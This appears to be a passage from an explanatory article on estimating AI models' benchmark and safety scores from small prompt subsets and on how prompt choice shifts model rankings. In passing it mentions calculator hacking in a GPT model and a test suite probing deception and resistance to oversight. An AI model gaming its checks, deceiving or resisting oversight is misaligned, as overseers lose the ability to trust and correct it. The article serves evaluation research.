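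A forecast from the ten highest scores is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample. It also assumes that the riskiest prompts in a larger sample continue the pattern of those in the smaller one. A separate group of dangerous prompts can break that pattern. A random sample of 900 prompts from the fictional chatbot's traffic has a 41% chance of containing no crisis prompts. Without any, even the riskiest writing and coding requests in the sample could not show how model A responds to someone in despair.

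The method does not account for changes in what people ask. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, but attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and users find new things to do with it. Like reweighting, the forecast cannot correct for kinds of use missing from the pool.

Testers can search directly for prompts that cause a failure instead of relying on a pool. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may turn up failures too rare to occur in use, and may miss real dangers by targeting the wrong kind of attack.

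## Choosing a small subset from earlier models' answers

Many published benchmarks come with a record of how earlier models did on every question. Several methods save the cost of a full run by using these records to pick a small subset of the questions, then estimating a new model's score on the whole benchmark from its results on that subset.

These methods all aim to reproduce scores on an existing benchmark, which may not resemble deployment. A small version of SWE-bench that reproduced every model's score exactly would still contain too many bug fixes, as the full version does. A developer could apply the same methods to a large random sample of its own traffic, but the studies in this section used published benchmarks.

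In a made-up benchmark of 100 questions, four earlier models have answered every question. The questions are grouped so that the same models passed every question in a group and the other models failed all of them.

| Group | Questions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 50 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Arithmetic | 30 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
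| Law | 15 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Puzzles | 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Score | 100 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |

### Anchor points

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) proposed clustering questions by how models answer them instead of by their text. In the example, a tester would ask one question from each of the four groups and weight the results by 50, 30, 15 and 5. A new model that answered only the first two correctly would get an estimated score of 80%.

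The actual method uses each earlier model's confidence in the correct answer, which carries more information than a pass or a failure. The distance between two questions is 1 minus the correlation between the models' confidence on them, so two questions are close if models that are more confident on one also tend to be more confident on the other. k-medoids then groups the questions into clusters and picks the central question of each, called an anchor point. Each anchor point is weighted by the size of its cluster.

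Vivek and colleagues tested the method on six language-classification benchmarks with 87 combinations of model and prompt wording. They used ten combinations as the earlier models and ranked the other 77 using 1 to 30 questions. Averaged over those subset sizes, Kendall's tau with the ranking on the full benchmark was 0.61 for anchor points, 0.53 for random questions, and 0.33 for questions chosen with a general-purpose text embedding.

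Similar wording was often a poor predictor of similar results. Among six subjects from the MMLU exam, high-school physics and college physics shared the most vocabulary, but models' results on them were often not closely related. A college chemistry question was as likely to have its nearest neighbour in clinical knowledge as in college chemistry.

Anchor points have less of an advantage in larger subsets. Vivek and colleagues report that the correlation levels off as the number of questions approaches 100, and that random selection can then do better.

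### Item response theory and tinyBenchmarks

A year later, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, added item response theory, a set of statistical models that designers of school and university tests use to compare questions and candidates. In its simplest form, each AI model has an ability θ, and its chance of passing a question is

1 / (1 + e^(−αθ + β))

The question's discrimination, α, is how steeply that chance rises with ability. Its difficulty is the ability at which the chance is 50%, which is β/α. If a question has a difficulty of zero and an α of 2, a model with an ability of −1 passes 12% of the time and a model with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time. If α is 0.5 instead, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the question is much less useful for telling which model is better. The version in tinyBenchmarks gives each model several abilities, so a model can be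 good at law and bad at arithmetic.

Maia Polo and colleagues estimated α and β for every question from the earlier models' results, clustered the questions by these values, and kept the question nearest each cluster's centre. They then estimated a new model's abilities from its answers to the chosen questions and used the formula to predict its chance of answering each remaining question correctly. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the predictions would make up more than 99% of the estimated score. To rely less on the predictions, they combined this score with the cluster-weighted average of the observed answers to get the final estimate.

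With 100 questions per test, the average error was about 2 percentage points on four popular benchmarks. Grouping questions directly by which models passed them worked less well for 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance, but the version based on item response theory was only slightly affected.

The method also did well on newer models, but some of these were only slightly newer. In the main MMLU example, the test models came out between 30 December and 18 January. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, and they recommend updating the chosen questions regularly.

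### Questions on which models disagree

The main argument against seeking varied prompts comes from Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. They argue that "promoting diversity among samples is not essential" and that a tester should choose the questions on which earlier models' answers differ most. One of their measures of disagreement is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

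H(average of the models' answers) − average of H(each model's answers)

Each model's answer is a list of probabilities, one for every option, and H is the entropy of that list. The divergence is high when each model puts most of its probability on one option but the option differs between models. It is zero when all the models give the same probabilities, even if these are spread over many options. A second measure takes the highest probability any model gives each option and adds these up. If every model puts all its probability on one option, the total is 1 when they all pick the same option and 3 when they pick three different ones.

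Rubinstein and colleagues prove that the question with the highest divergence gives the most information about a new model's score. The proof assumes that no two earlier models have the same score, so knowing the score is equivalent to knowing which model has it. Any information that helps identify the model therefore counts fully as information about the score, even if it does little to narrow the score down.

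In the made-up benchmark, arithmetic and law questions both divide the models two against two, so they have equal divergence if we treat pass and fail as the two answers. But the arithmetic result predicts a model's score more accurately. A tester who knew only that result would guess 87.5% after a pass and 57.5% after a failure, and would be off by 7.5 points either way. With only the law result, the best guesses would be 80% and 65%, and the error would be 15 points. The proof also ranks questions one at a time, so it doesn't show that the top 100 make the best set of 100.

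A plain average over such questions would be a bad estimate of a model's full score. In the example, a suite of arithmetic and law questions would give Model 1 0% instead of 50%. DISCO therefore joins a model's answer probabilities on the chosen questions into one list, which the paper calls a signature. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns from earlier models how signatures relate to full scores.

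The tests used 424 models from a public leaderboard, with those published before 13 January 2024 as the earlier models. These are the average errors in percentage points with 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Method | MMLU | HellaSwag | Winogrande | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 3.45 | 2.85 | 3.60 | 2.61 |
| Random questions, learned prediction | 1.81 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 1.72 |
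| Questions with the most disagreement, learned prediction | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.47 |

Choosing questions by disagreement helped on all four, but 69% to 89% of the total improvement came from adding the learned prediction to random questions. Forcing the choices to spread evenly over MMLU's 57 subjects slightly lowered the rank correlation with the full results, from 0.987 to 0.978, which supports the claim that varied subjects are not essential for this target.

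The method needs records from many models. With 382 earlier models, the rank correlation on MMLU was 0.987, but with 30 it was only 0.844, below the 0.916 for a plain average over random questions. It also needs probabilities for a fixed list of answers, so it does not work for prompts that call for a written reply, which include most of what chatbot users send.

### When new models are better than old ones

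*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Every method could run a new model on only 50 prompts.

In the first test, they divided the models into earlier and new ones at random. In the second, the earlier models were the worse-scoring half and the new ones were the top 30%. These are the average errors in percentage points for some of the methods:

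| Method | Random division | New models better |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random subset plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks' mixed estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Inverse probability correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In the first test, a regression trained to predict the full score from results on a random subset reduced the error by 37% on average, compared with using the subset's mean score as the estimate. Searching 10,000 subsets for a better one increased the reduction only to 42%. The choice of prompts therefore mattered much less than using past results to predict the full score, as in the DISCO figures.

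The same regression roughly tripled the error when the new models were better than any it had been fitted on, probably because it pulled their estimated scores back towards the range of the earlier models' scores. A plain average avoids this because it doesn't use earlier models' results.

Only the last method in the table beat the plain average in both tests. Its full name is augmented inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means inclusion probability. The tester draws n of the benchmark's N prompts at random, so all have the same inclusion probability. A regression then learns to predict the new model's result on a prompt from the earlier models' results on that prompt. The estimate is

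observed average + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on the rest − predicted average on the sample)

Suppose a new model passes 70% of a small random sample. The regression predicts a pass rate of 72% on the sample and 66% on the rest, which suggests that the sample was about six points too easy. Subtracting those six points gives a corrected estimate of about 64%. Bad predictions make this correction less useful, but the estimate is still based on the observed results.

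The correction beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were better, but it reduced the error by only 12.6% with 50 prompts and 2.3% with 200.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a plain average over twice as many random prompts beats every method in both tests. Their figures support this only in the second test, where the new models are better. There, the plain average had an error of 3.1 points with 100 random prompts, compared with 4.0 for the best method with 50. In the first test, the best method had the lower error, at 2.7 points with 50 prompts compared with 3.3 for the plain average with 100.

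Rubinstein and colleagues object that splitting models by score creates an artificial stress test, and argue that splitting them by date is more realistic. Their method did as well on a split by date as on a random one. But a split by date is demanding only to the extent that the newer models differ from the older ones, and models from one leaderboard may be very similar. A developer testing a model that is better than all its predecessors is in a situation closer to Zhang and colleagues' second test.

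### Easy and hard draws

Random selection also did well in a larger comparison from November 2026. Ling, Zhong and colleagues, in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), tested methods on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the items. They also introduced BestRand, which draws many random subsets and keeps the one that best matches the larger pool. These are the average errors in percentage points over six subset sizes:

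| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 with images | 10 for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
| Random | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |

The agent benchmarks have larger errors partly because some are small. One has only 89 tasks, so 2% of it is about two tasks.

The comparison gave every method results from only five earlier models, which put methods that learn from past results at a disadvantage. Maia Polo and colleagues had results from nearly 300 models for MMLU, and Vivek and colleagues used at least ten models. When Ling and colleagues supplied results from up to 1,000 models, the best of the learning methods did about as well as BestRand. The table is therefore most relevant to new benchmarks, which have results from only a few models.

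Ling and colleagues also tested choosing prompts by their text alone within single benchmarks, where facility location and independent sets often had much larger errors than random selection. This fits the earlier suspicion that facility location did well on a combined set of 35 benchmarks largely because it spread its choices across them.

Random selection usually works well but sometimes goes badly wrong, and Ling and colleagues trace much of this to a common shift. Models tend to fail on the same items. If a random draw happens to contain too many easy items, nearly every model's score comes out too high, and too many hard items make nearly every score too low. The common shift is the average of these errors across models. Its standard deviation is

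s = σ × √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Here k is the number of items drawn from a benchmark of N, M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of one model's results across items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. The formula assumes that σ and ρ are the same for all models.

Suppose a tester draws 100 items from 10,000 to test 20 models, each of which passes 80% of the benchmark, so σ is 0.4. If the models' failures were unrelated, s would be 0.9 percentage points. If their failures had a correlation of 0.4, s would be 2.6 points, and with 1,000 models it would still be 2.5. Testing more models doesn't average the shift away, because they all face the same easy or hard items.

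In most draws the common shift is small, and the remaining error comes mainly from differences between individual models. But the average error is never smaller than the common shift. In the example with 20 models, the shift exceeds 5 points in about one draw in 18, and in those draws the average error also exceeds 5 points.

BestRand tries to avoid such draws. For a subset of 100 items, its default settings work as follows:

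1. Draw 400 items at random from the benchmark and run five earlier models on them.
2. Calculate each model's average score on the 400.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of 100 from the 400, and calculate the five models' scores on each.
4. Keep the subset on which the five scores are closest to those on the 400, and run the new models on it.

This takes 2,000 answers from earlier models, compared with about 70,000 for running the five models on all of MMLU. The third step reuses the answers from the first, so it needs no new ones.

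Matching helps more when the five models' answers better predict which items are easy for the other models. If those answers explain 75% of the variance in the common shift, perfect matching would halve the shift's standard deviation, from 2.6 to 1.3 points in the example. When the earlier models were all older than the new ones and the subset kept 20% of the items, BestRand had an average error of 1.73 points, compared with 2.01 for random selection and 2.27 for tinyBenchmarks.

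The benefit is limited to estimating the scores themselves, because a similar shift in all models' scores barely affects their ranking. On the text benchmarks, the average rank correlation with the full results was 0.922 for BestRand and 0.921 for random selection.

### Prompts that every earlier model passed

In a safety suite, the prompts that look least informative may be the ones a tester most needs to keep. A prompt that every earlier model passed doesn't distinguish between those models, but a new model may still fail it. For example, calculator hacking first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so earlier models would have passed the prompts that provoke it.

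Suppose a safety benchmark has 10,000 prompts, and every earlier model passed the same 9,000 of them. A new model fails 1% of those, or 90 prompts. The chance that a subset of 100 reveals any of these new failures depends on how the tester chooses it:

| Method | Prompts from the 9,000 | Chance of finding a new failure |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement | 0 | 0% |
| Clusters of prompts with identical pass-or-fail records | 1 | 1% |
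| Random | About 90 | About 60% |

The first row applies only if at least 100 of the other prompts show some disagreement. In the second row, one prompt represents all 9,000. If the new model fails it, the estimated failure rate rises by 90 percentage points, and if it passes, the estimate misses the problem entirely. Clustering by confidence could divide the 9,000 into several groups, since models can pass with different degrees of confidence. Item response theory would treat most of them as very easy and predict that a capable new model passes nearly all of the ones it wasn't tested on.

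None of these studies measured how often small subsets miss new safety failures. Ling and colleagues included a cybersecurity benchmark, but they measured errors in scores rather than missed failures. Vivek and colleagues found that on one dataset, the anchor points represented a small group of unusual examples badly with every random seed and subset size they tried. They warn that small evaluation sets may leave out minority cases, such as languages with little training data.

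Earlier models' answers are still useful for dividing the prompts into strata. In the example, a tester could draw 300 prompts at random from the 9,000 and 100 from the other 1,000. Reweighting would keep the estimated failure rate unbiased, and the chance of finding at least one of the 90 new failures would be about 95%.

If the new model failed only one of the 9,000 prompts, the same suite would include that prompt 3% of the time. Developers should, if possible, run the whole safety benchmark before releasing a model and use small subsets for frequent checks during training. Ling and colleagues likewise recommend reporting full results in final evaluations.

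## How the choice of prompts affects model rankings

Changing the prompts can reorder models in two ways. If a tester draws a new suite by the same method, scores shift a little by chance, and models with similar scores may swap places. This happens less as the suite grows. If the tester switches to a method that gives some kinds of prompts more weight, models with different strengths may swap places. A larger suite doesn't prevent this second kind of change, because it only makes each method's ranking more certain.

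### Measuring agreement between rankings

Earlier sections compared rankings with Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. For two rankings of the same m models, Kendall's tau is

τ = (C − D) / (m(m − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs that have the same order in both rankings, D is the number that have opposite orders, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the number of places d that each model moves:

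ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho are both 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With five models, swapping the top two gives a tau of 0.8 and a rho of 0.9. Moving the bottom model to the top, and all the others down one place, gives a tau of 0.2 and a rho of 0, because rho squares each model's change in rank, which gives long moves more influence. Tau is easier to interpret because, if there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) calls this share pairwise ranking accuracy.

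Neither correlation gives special weight to first place, which may be all a buyer cares about. Top-rank retention is the share of redraws in which the same model comes first. If the two best models are nearly equal, retention can be close to 50% even when tau is high.

The result also depends on what each redrawn ranking is compared with. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the 35% of questions that scored best on its quality measures. The resulting ranking of 14 models had an average tau of 0.93 with the ranking on the full benchmarks. The paper also resampled sets of that size 100 times, and the resulting rankings had an average tau of only 0.69 with one another. The number of model pairs that two rankings order differently can't exceed the number where the first differs from a third ranking plus the number where the second does. Resampled sets that average 0.69 with one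 another can therefore average at most about 0.85 with the full ranking, so the selected questions, at 0.93, matched the full ranking better than a typical resampled set would.

### Why models A and B swap places

The fictional chatbot's operator can get two opposite rankings of models A and B from suites of the same size:

| | 1,000 random prompts | 250 prompts of each kind, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
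| Expected failure rate, A | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Expected failure rate, B | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Better model | A | B |
| Expected gap | 0.29 points | 3.6 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Chance of finding this order | 69% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the two models' failures are independent and that a coin toss settles any ties. The random suite would need about 64,000 prompts to make its ranking as certain as the other suite's.

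B's lead in the equal suite is much more certain, but it only shows that B fails less often when personal crises count as much as all writing requests together. The uncertain ranking is more useful to an operator who wants to know which model will fail less often in use, because it at least estimates that.

The usage-weighted gap between the models is

Σ Wₕ(aₕ − bₕ)

where Wₕ is the weight of each kind of prompt and aₕ and bₕ are the models' failure rates on it. Coding and health drop out because the models do equally well on them. A leads by 0.5 points on writing, and B leads by 15 points on crises, so A ranks first only if writing has more than 30 times the weight of crises. In the chatbot's traffic it has 600 times the weight, and in the equal suite the two have the same weight. If one model did at least as well as the other on every kind of prompt, no choice of weights could put it behind.

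The operator can get both rankings from the equal suite alone. Reweighting its results to match the traffic would put A ahead about 65% of the time, almost as often as the random suite does. The same answers can therefore give a firm ranking with equal weights but only a tentative one with traffic weights.

### Difficulty that all models share

Rankings are often more stable than the scores they are based on. If a random draw of prompts is unusually easy and lowers two models' failure rates by two points each, the gap between them doesn't change. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, describe each score as the sum of the model's true ability, a difficulty term that all models share, and terms that they don't all share. Subtracting one score from another removes the shared difficulty, so the common shift from the previous section can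 make almost every score too high while barely changing the ranking.

Prompt difficulty cancels out of a comparison between models only if they answer the same prompts, and even then only the difficulty they share cancels. A sample with too many law questions, for example, still favours whichever model is better at law.

### How much rankings change between draws

A hundred prompts are often too few to rank similar models reliably. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine models on questions about marked points in photographs, such as which of two points is closer to the camera. They drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from a larger pool and found that the models' ranking could change completely from one set to another.

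They attribute the changes in ranking partly to the small size of the sets and partly to the difficulty of the tasks, since results vary most when models pass about half the time. The models' scores were also close. On one task from BLINK, the benchmark they were examining, seven of the nine models scored between 70.6% and 77.7%. The standard error of a 75% score on 100 questions is 4.3 points, so we should expect the order to change with a different set of questions. Larger sets gave much narrower error bars.

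The markers' appearance still affected the results on a larger set of the depth questions. Llama 4 Scout ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash when the markers were red, but below it when they were blue. To check whether such effects were due to chance, Feng and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same images with different markers, so differences in image difficulty did not affect the comparison.

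A more reassuring result comes from KINA, a test of 899 questions in 261 fields of knowledge. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, ran 42 models on it, then repeatedly drew smaller sets, stratified by discipline. These are the results of a preliminary analysis with 1,000 draws of each size:

| Share of questions kept | Kendall's tau with full ranking, top ten | Top-rank retention |
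|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.93 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 100% |

A tau of 0.89 means that about 2.5 of the 45 pairs were in a different order. The smaller sets are part of the full set, so some of the agreement is automatic, especially at 90%. The 50% row is the most useful because the average of half a sample, drawn without repeats, differs from the full sample's average by about as much as the full sample's average differs from that of an unlimited supply of similar questions. The 0.89 is therefore a rough guide to how closely the 899-question ranking would match one based on that unlimited supply. Jin and colleagues advise against interpreting gaps of less than about 2 points.

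Stratification keeps the mix of disciplines fixed, so these figures don't show how a different mix would affect the rankings. Engineering and science make up 57% of KINA's questions. On the published scores, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B beats GLM-5 by 3.0 points, above the 2-point limit. If the 12 disciplines counted equally, GLM-5 would lead by 0.8 points. That lead would be weak evidence of a real difference, because history and philosophy have only 13 questions each. But the reversal shows that a gap can persist when the questions are redrawn and still depend on how the disciplines are weighted.

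Most neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard have scores too close to show which is better. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbours from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors. If that were the true difference, a new sample of questions would keep the two models in the same order only about 57% of the time.

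### Redrawing questions or whole subjects

An estimate of the noise from the choice of prompts depends on whether the tester imagines redrawing individual questions or whole subjects. Redrawing individual MMLU questions keeps the mix of its 57 subjects almost the same, while redrawing whole subjects might leave out law and include chemistry twice. Redrawing questions suits a claim about these 57 subjects, but for a claim about knowledge in general, redrawing subjects is more suitable.

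Yang and Chen compared redrawing individual questions with redrawing whole subjects, using five versions of a small Qwen model that they had trained in different ways. Each version's score was the average of its results on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. When they redrew questions, MMLU accounted for only 9.0% of the variance of this score, because it has so many questions. When they redrew MMLU's subjects, its share rose to 86.7%. GSM8K's contribution was the same in both cases, so MMLU's must have grown about 66-fold. MMLU's 57 subjects are a small sample for a claim about knowledge in general.

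However, the gaps between the five versions hardly became less certain, because an unlucky mix of subjects hurt all five alike. Redrawing subjects raised the total variance of a score nearly sevenfold, but it also raised the typical correlation between two versions' scores from 0.46 to 0.92. The share of the variance that two versions don't have in common fell from 54% to 8%, also a factor of nearly seven, so the amount of unshared variance stayed about the same.

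Models from different developers may be strong and weak in different subjects, so less of the error may cancel when they are compared. Even so, redrawing MMLU's subjects raised the standard error of the first-place model's lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard only from 0.40 to 0.41 points. The third-place model's lead fell from 1.81 standard errors to 1.61, just below the 1.645 that Yang and Chen required. The effect was limited because MMLU was only one of six benchmarks in that ranking.

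### Leaderboards under different weights

Weighting every prompt equally makes sense only if the benchmark's prompts are a representative sample of the use that matters, as Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. When they reweighted the prompts within four benchmarks, scores changed by up to 10% and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

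The study used several kinds of weights. One grouped prompts on which models had similar results into clusters and kept only the central prompt of each. Others gave more weight to prompts far from the centre of their cluster, or to prompts near it. The study also tried completely random weights, which change an average by about as much as redrawing the prompts would. Statisticians use such weights to estimate this chance variation, a method called the Bayesian bootstrap, so they don't show the effect of favouring one kind of prompt. Keeping only the central prompts also adds noise, because it makes the benchmark smaller. The largest changes in rank may therefore reflect a mixture of chance and real differences between kinds of prompts.

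The effect is clearer on leaderboards where users submit their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on one of these, LMArena, differed sharply between categories of prompts, particularly for data processing and mathematics. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many people ask about each category.

Someone who wants to promote a model can exploit this. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated adding prompts in whichever language favoured a given model. Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and Croatian prompts moved another from 38th to 23rd. The simulations added at most 10,000 prompts, about a tenth of the total, and as few as 500 changed some ranks. An operator might notice a sudden increase in Croatian prompts, but choosing prompts by features such as creativity or mathematical content worked almost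 as well, with gains of up to 14 places.

A leaderboard based on real users' prompts represents only the people who use it. Someone can shift its rankings by adding prompts, even if every vote is honest, because the added prompts change how much each kind of prompt counts. An ordinary change in the user base might do the same.

### The trade-off between diversity and stability

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) first described a general trade-off: the more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank the models, the more its overall ranking can shift after changes that should not matter. The paper treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

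Their measure of diversity is a reversed version of Kendall's W, a statistic related to tau. For n tasks and m models, it is

1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Each model's total is the sum of its ranks over all the tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If two tasks rank three models in the same order, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, S is 8, and the diversity is 0. If the tasks rank them in opposite orders, every total is 4, S is 0, and the diversity is 1.

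They measure sensitivity as the largest change in the ranking that an irrelevant change can cause. For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change is replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This narrows the gaps between the models' scores on that task but should not change their order. A search algorithm looks for the share of answers to randomize in each task that would change the overall ranking most.

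Across seven benchmarks of this type, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. GLUE, an older collection of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst change reversed 11%. When sensitivity was defined as the furthest any single model moved in the ranking, the correlation was 0.77. Even GLUE was quite unstable by that measure, with one model moving 72% of the possible distance.

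Adding random answers to a task reduces its weight, so these changes are less trivial than they sound. In the fictional equal suite, B leads because of the crisis prompts. If coin tosses replaced 97% of the grades on those prompts, B's expected lead on them would shrink from 15 points to 0.45. A leads by 0.5 points on writing, so A would then rank first. Zhang and Hardt's main test allowed the search to randomise 99% or more of a task's answers, which almost removes the task. When at least half the answers in every task had to stay correct, the worst change on the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed the order of 13% of pairs.

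Changing the weights of the tasks can change the overall ranking only if the tasks rank the models differently. The experiments show how large this effect can be in real benchmarks, but they measure the worst case, not the effect of drawing another ordinary sample.

### Disagreement is not the same as varied prompts

Zhang and Hardt use "diversity" to mean the extent to which tasks rank models differently. A suite of very different prompts can have little diversity in this sense. They divided the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, at random into 20 tasks. The photographs showed a wide variety of things, yet the benchmark had the second-lowest sensitivity of all the benchmarks, just above an artificial one that repeated a single task 100 times. The independent-set study in the section on clustering fits this pattern, since its subsets of dissimilar prompts usually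 ranked models much as the full benchmarks did.

Model rankings can also differ between tasks because of noise. An artificial benchmark with entirely random scores had the highest diversity in the study. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 models, which are likely to perform similarly, so chance may explain part of its high diversity. Diversity sampling makes a ranking less stable only if it gives more weight to prompts on which the models have different strengths, or leaves too few prompts of each kind.

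Two sets of prompts may rank models differently partly because some models have had more practice with one type of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings agreed much better after every model had received some training on the task before the test, so part of the original disagreement reflected how familiar each model was with the type of question. Training the models first helps researchers compare underlying ability, but users don't retrain a model before asking it something, so the ranking without this training may predict their experience better.

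### Rankings based on wins

Some benchmarks rank models by mean win rate instead of average score. Mean win rate is how often a model beats another on a randomly chosen task. Using it keeps a very hard or very easy task from dominating the ranking through the size of its scores, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Three models have 10, 10 and 7 wins against one another, so the first two are tied. A fourth model then joins. It loses to the second model on all nine tasks but beats the first on three of them. The totals become 16, 19 and 9, and the second model takes the lead, although none of the original three has changed its order on any task. (The paper gives 17 instead of 16, which doesn't affect the result.)

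The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some problem of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more candidates, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking without letting one voter decide everything, overruling a unanimous preference, or letting the order of two candidates depend on the others. In over half of the 11 win-rate benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt tested, adding lower-ranked models could move one of the top models at least half of the possible distance. The correlation between diversity and pairs reversed was weaker here, at 0.61.

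Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that real benchmarks don't produce every possible set of rankings. They treat measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length as the voters. The problem disappears if the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model best and ranks the models on either side of it lower the farther away they are. Comparing models two at a time by majority vote then gives a consistent ranking that doesn't depend on which other models are included. On MMLU results, this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41%. Even when it holds, changing the weights can change the ranking, because giving one kind of measure more votes can change the majority.

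Adding models disturbs win rates more easily than average scores, but win rates are harder to rig by training on the benchmark's tasks, an advantage that Zhang and Hardt's test could not show. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to rank it first. On a collection of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under average score. On MMLU, it was 44.5 of the 57 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under average score. A few very large improvements are enough to produce a high average, but a high win rate requires beating other models on most tasks.

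### When different designs agree

Very different prompts can produce nearly the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll gave 15 models from four companies 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-5.4 flagged replies containing any behaviour it considered misaligned. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, which Anthropic developed to look for serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight, in long, invented conversations.

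Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.93. The agreement surprised the researchers because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary exchanges.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations, and don't know which is correct. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, a tester could learn a lot from a cheap representative sample about dangers it almost never contains. More cautiously, common failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, may largely determine Petri's overall score as well. Both methods would then be measuring a model's general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about rare, serious failures.

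The rankings may also have agreed because the models ranged from older to newer. Newer models generally did better in both sets of results, and if a newer model is better on nearly every kind of prompt, almost any weights will rank it above the older ones. Rankings would be less likely to agree on the latest models from competing companies, which are the ones most buyers compare.

The rankings have some weaknesses too. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but that check would not detect a bias that both judges shared.

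The agreement was much weaker for individual kinds of failure. For each of 18 categories, Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by their failure rates on WildChat and compared that ranking with the one from real use. The average rho was 0.57, better than chance but too low to rely on when choosing a model for one risk. An overall ranking can hide such differences, as it does for A and B. Ranking the models only on the most serious failures that Petri found would help show which of the two explanations is right.
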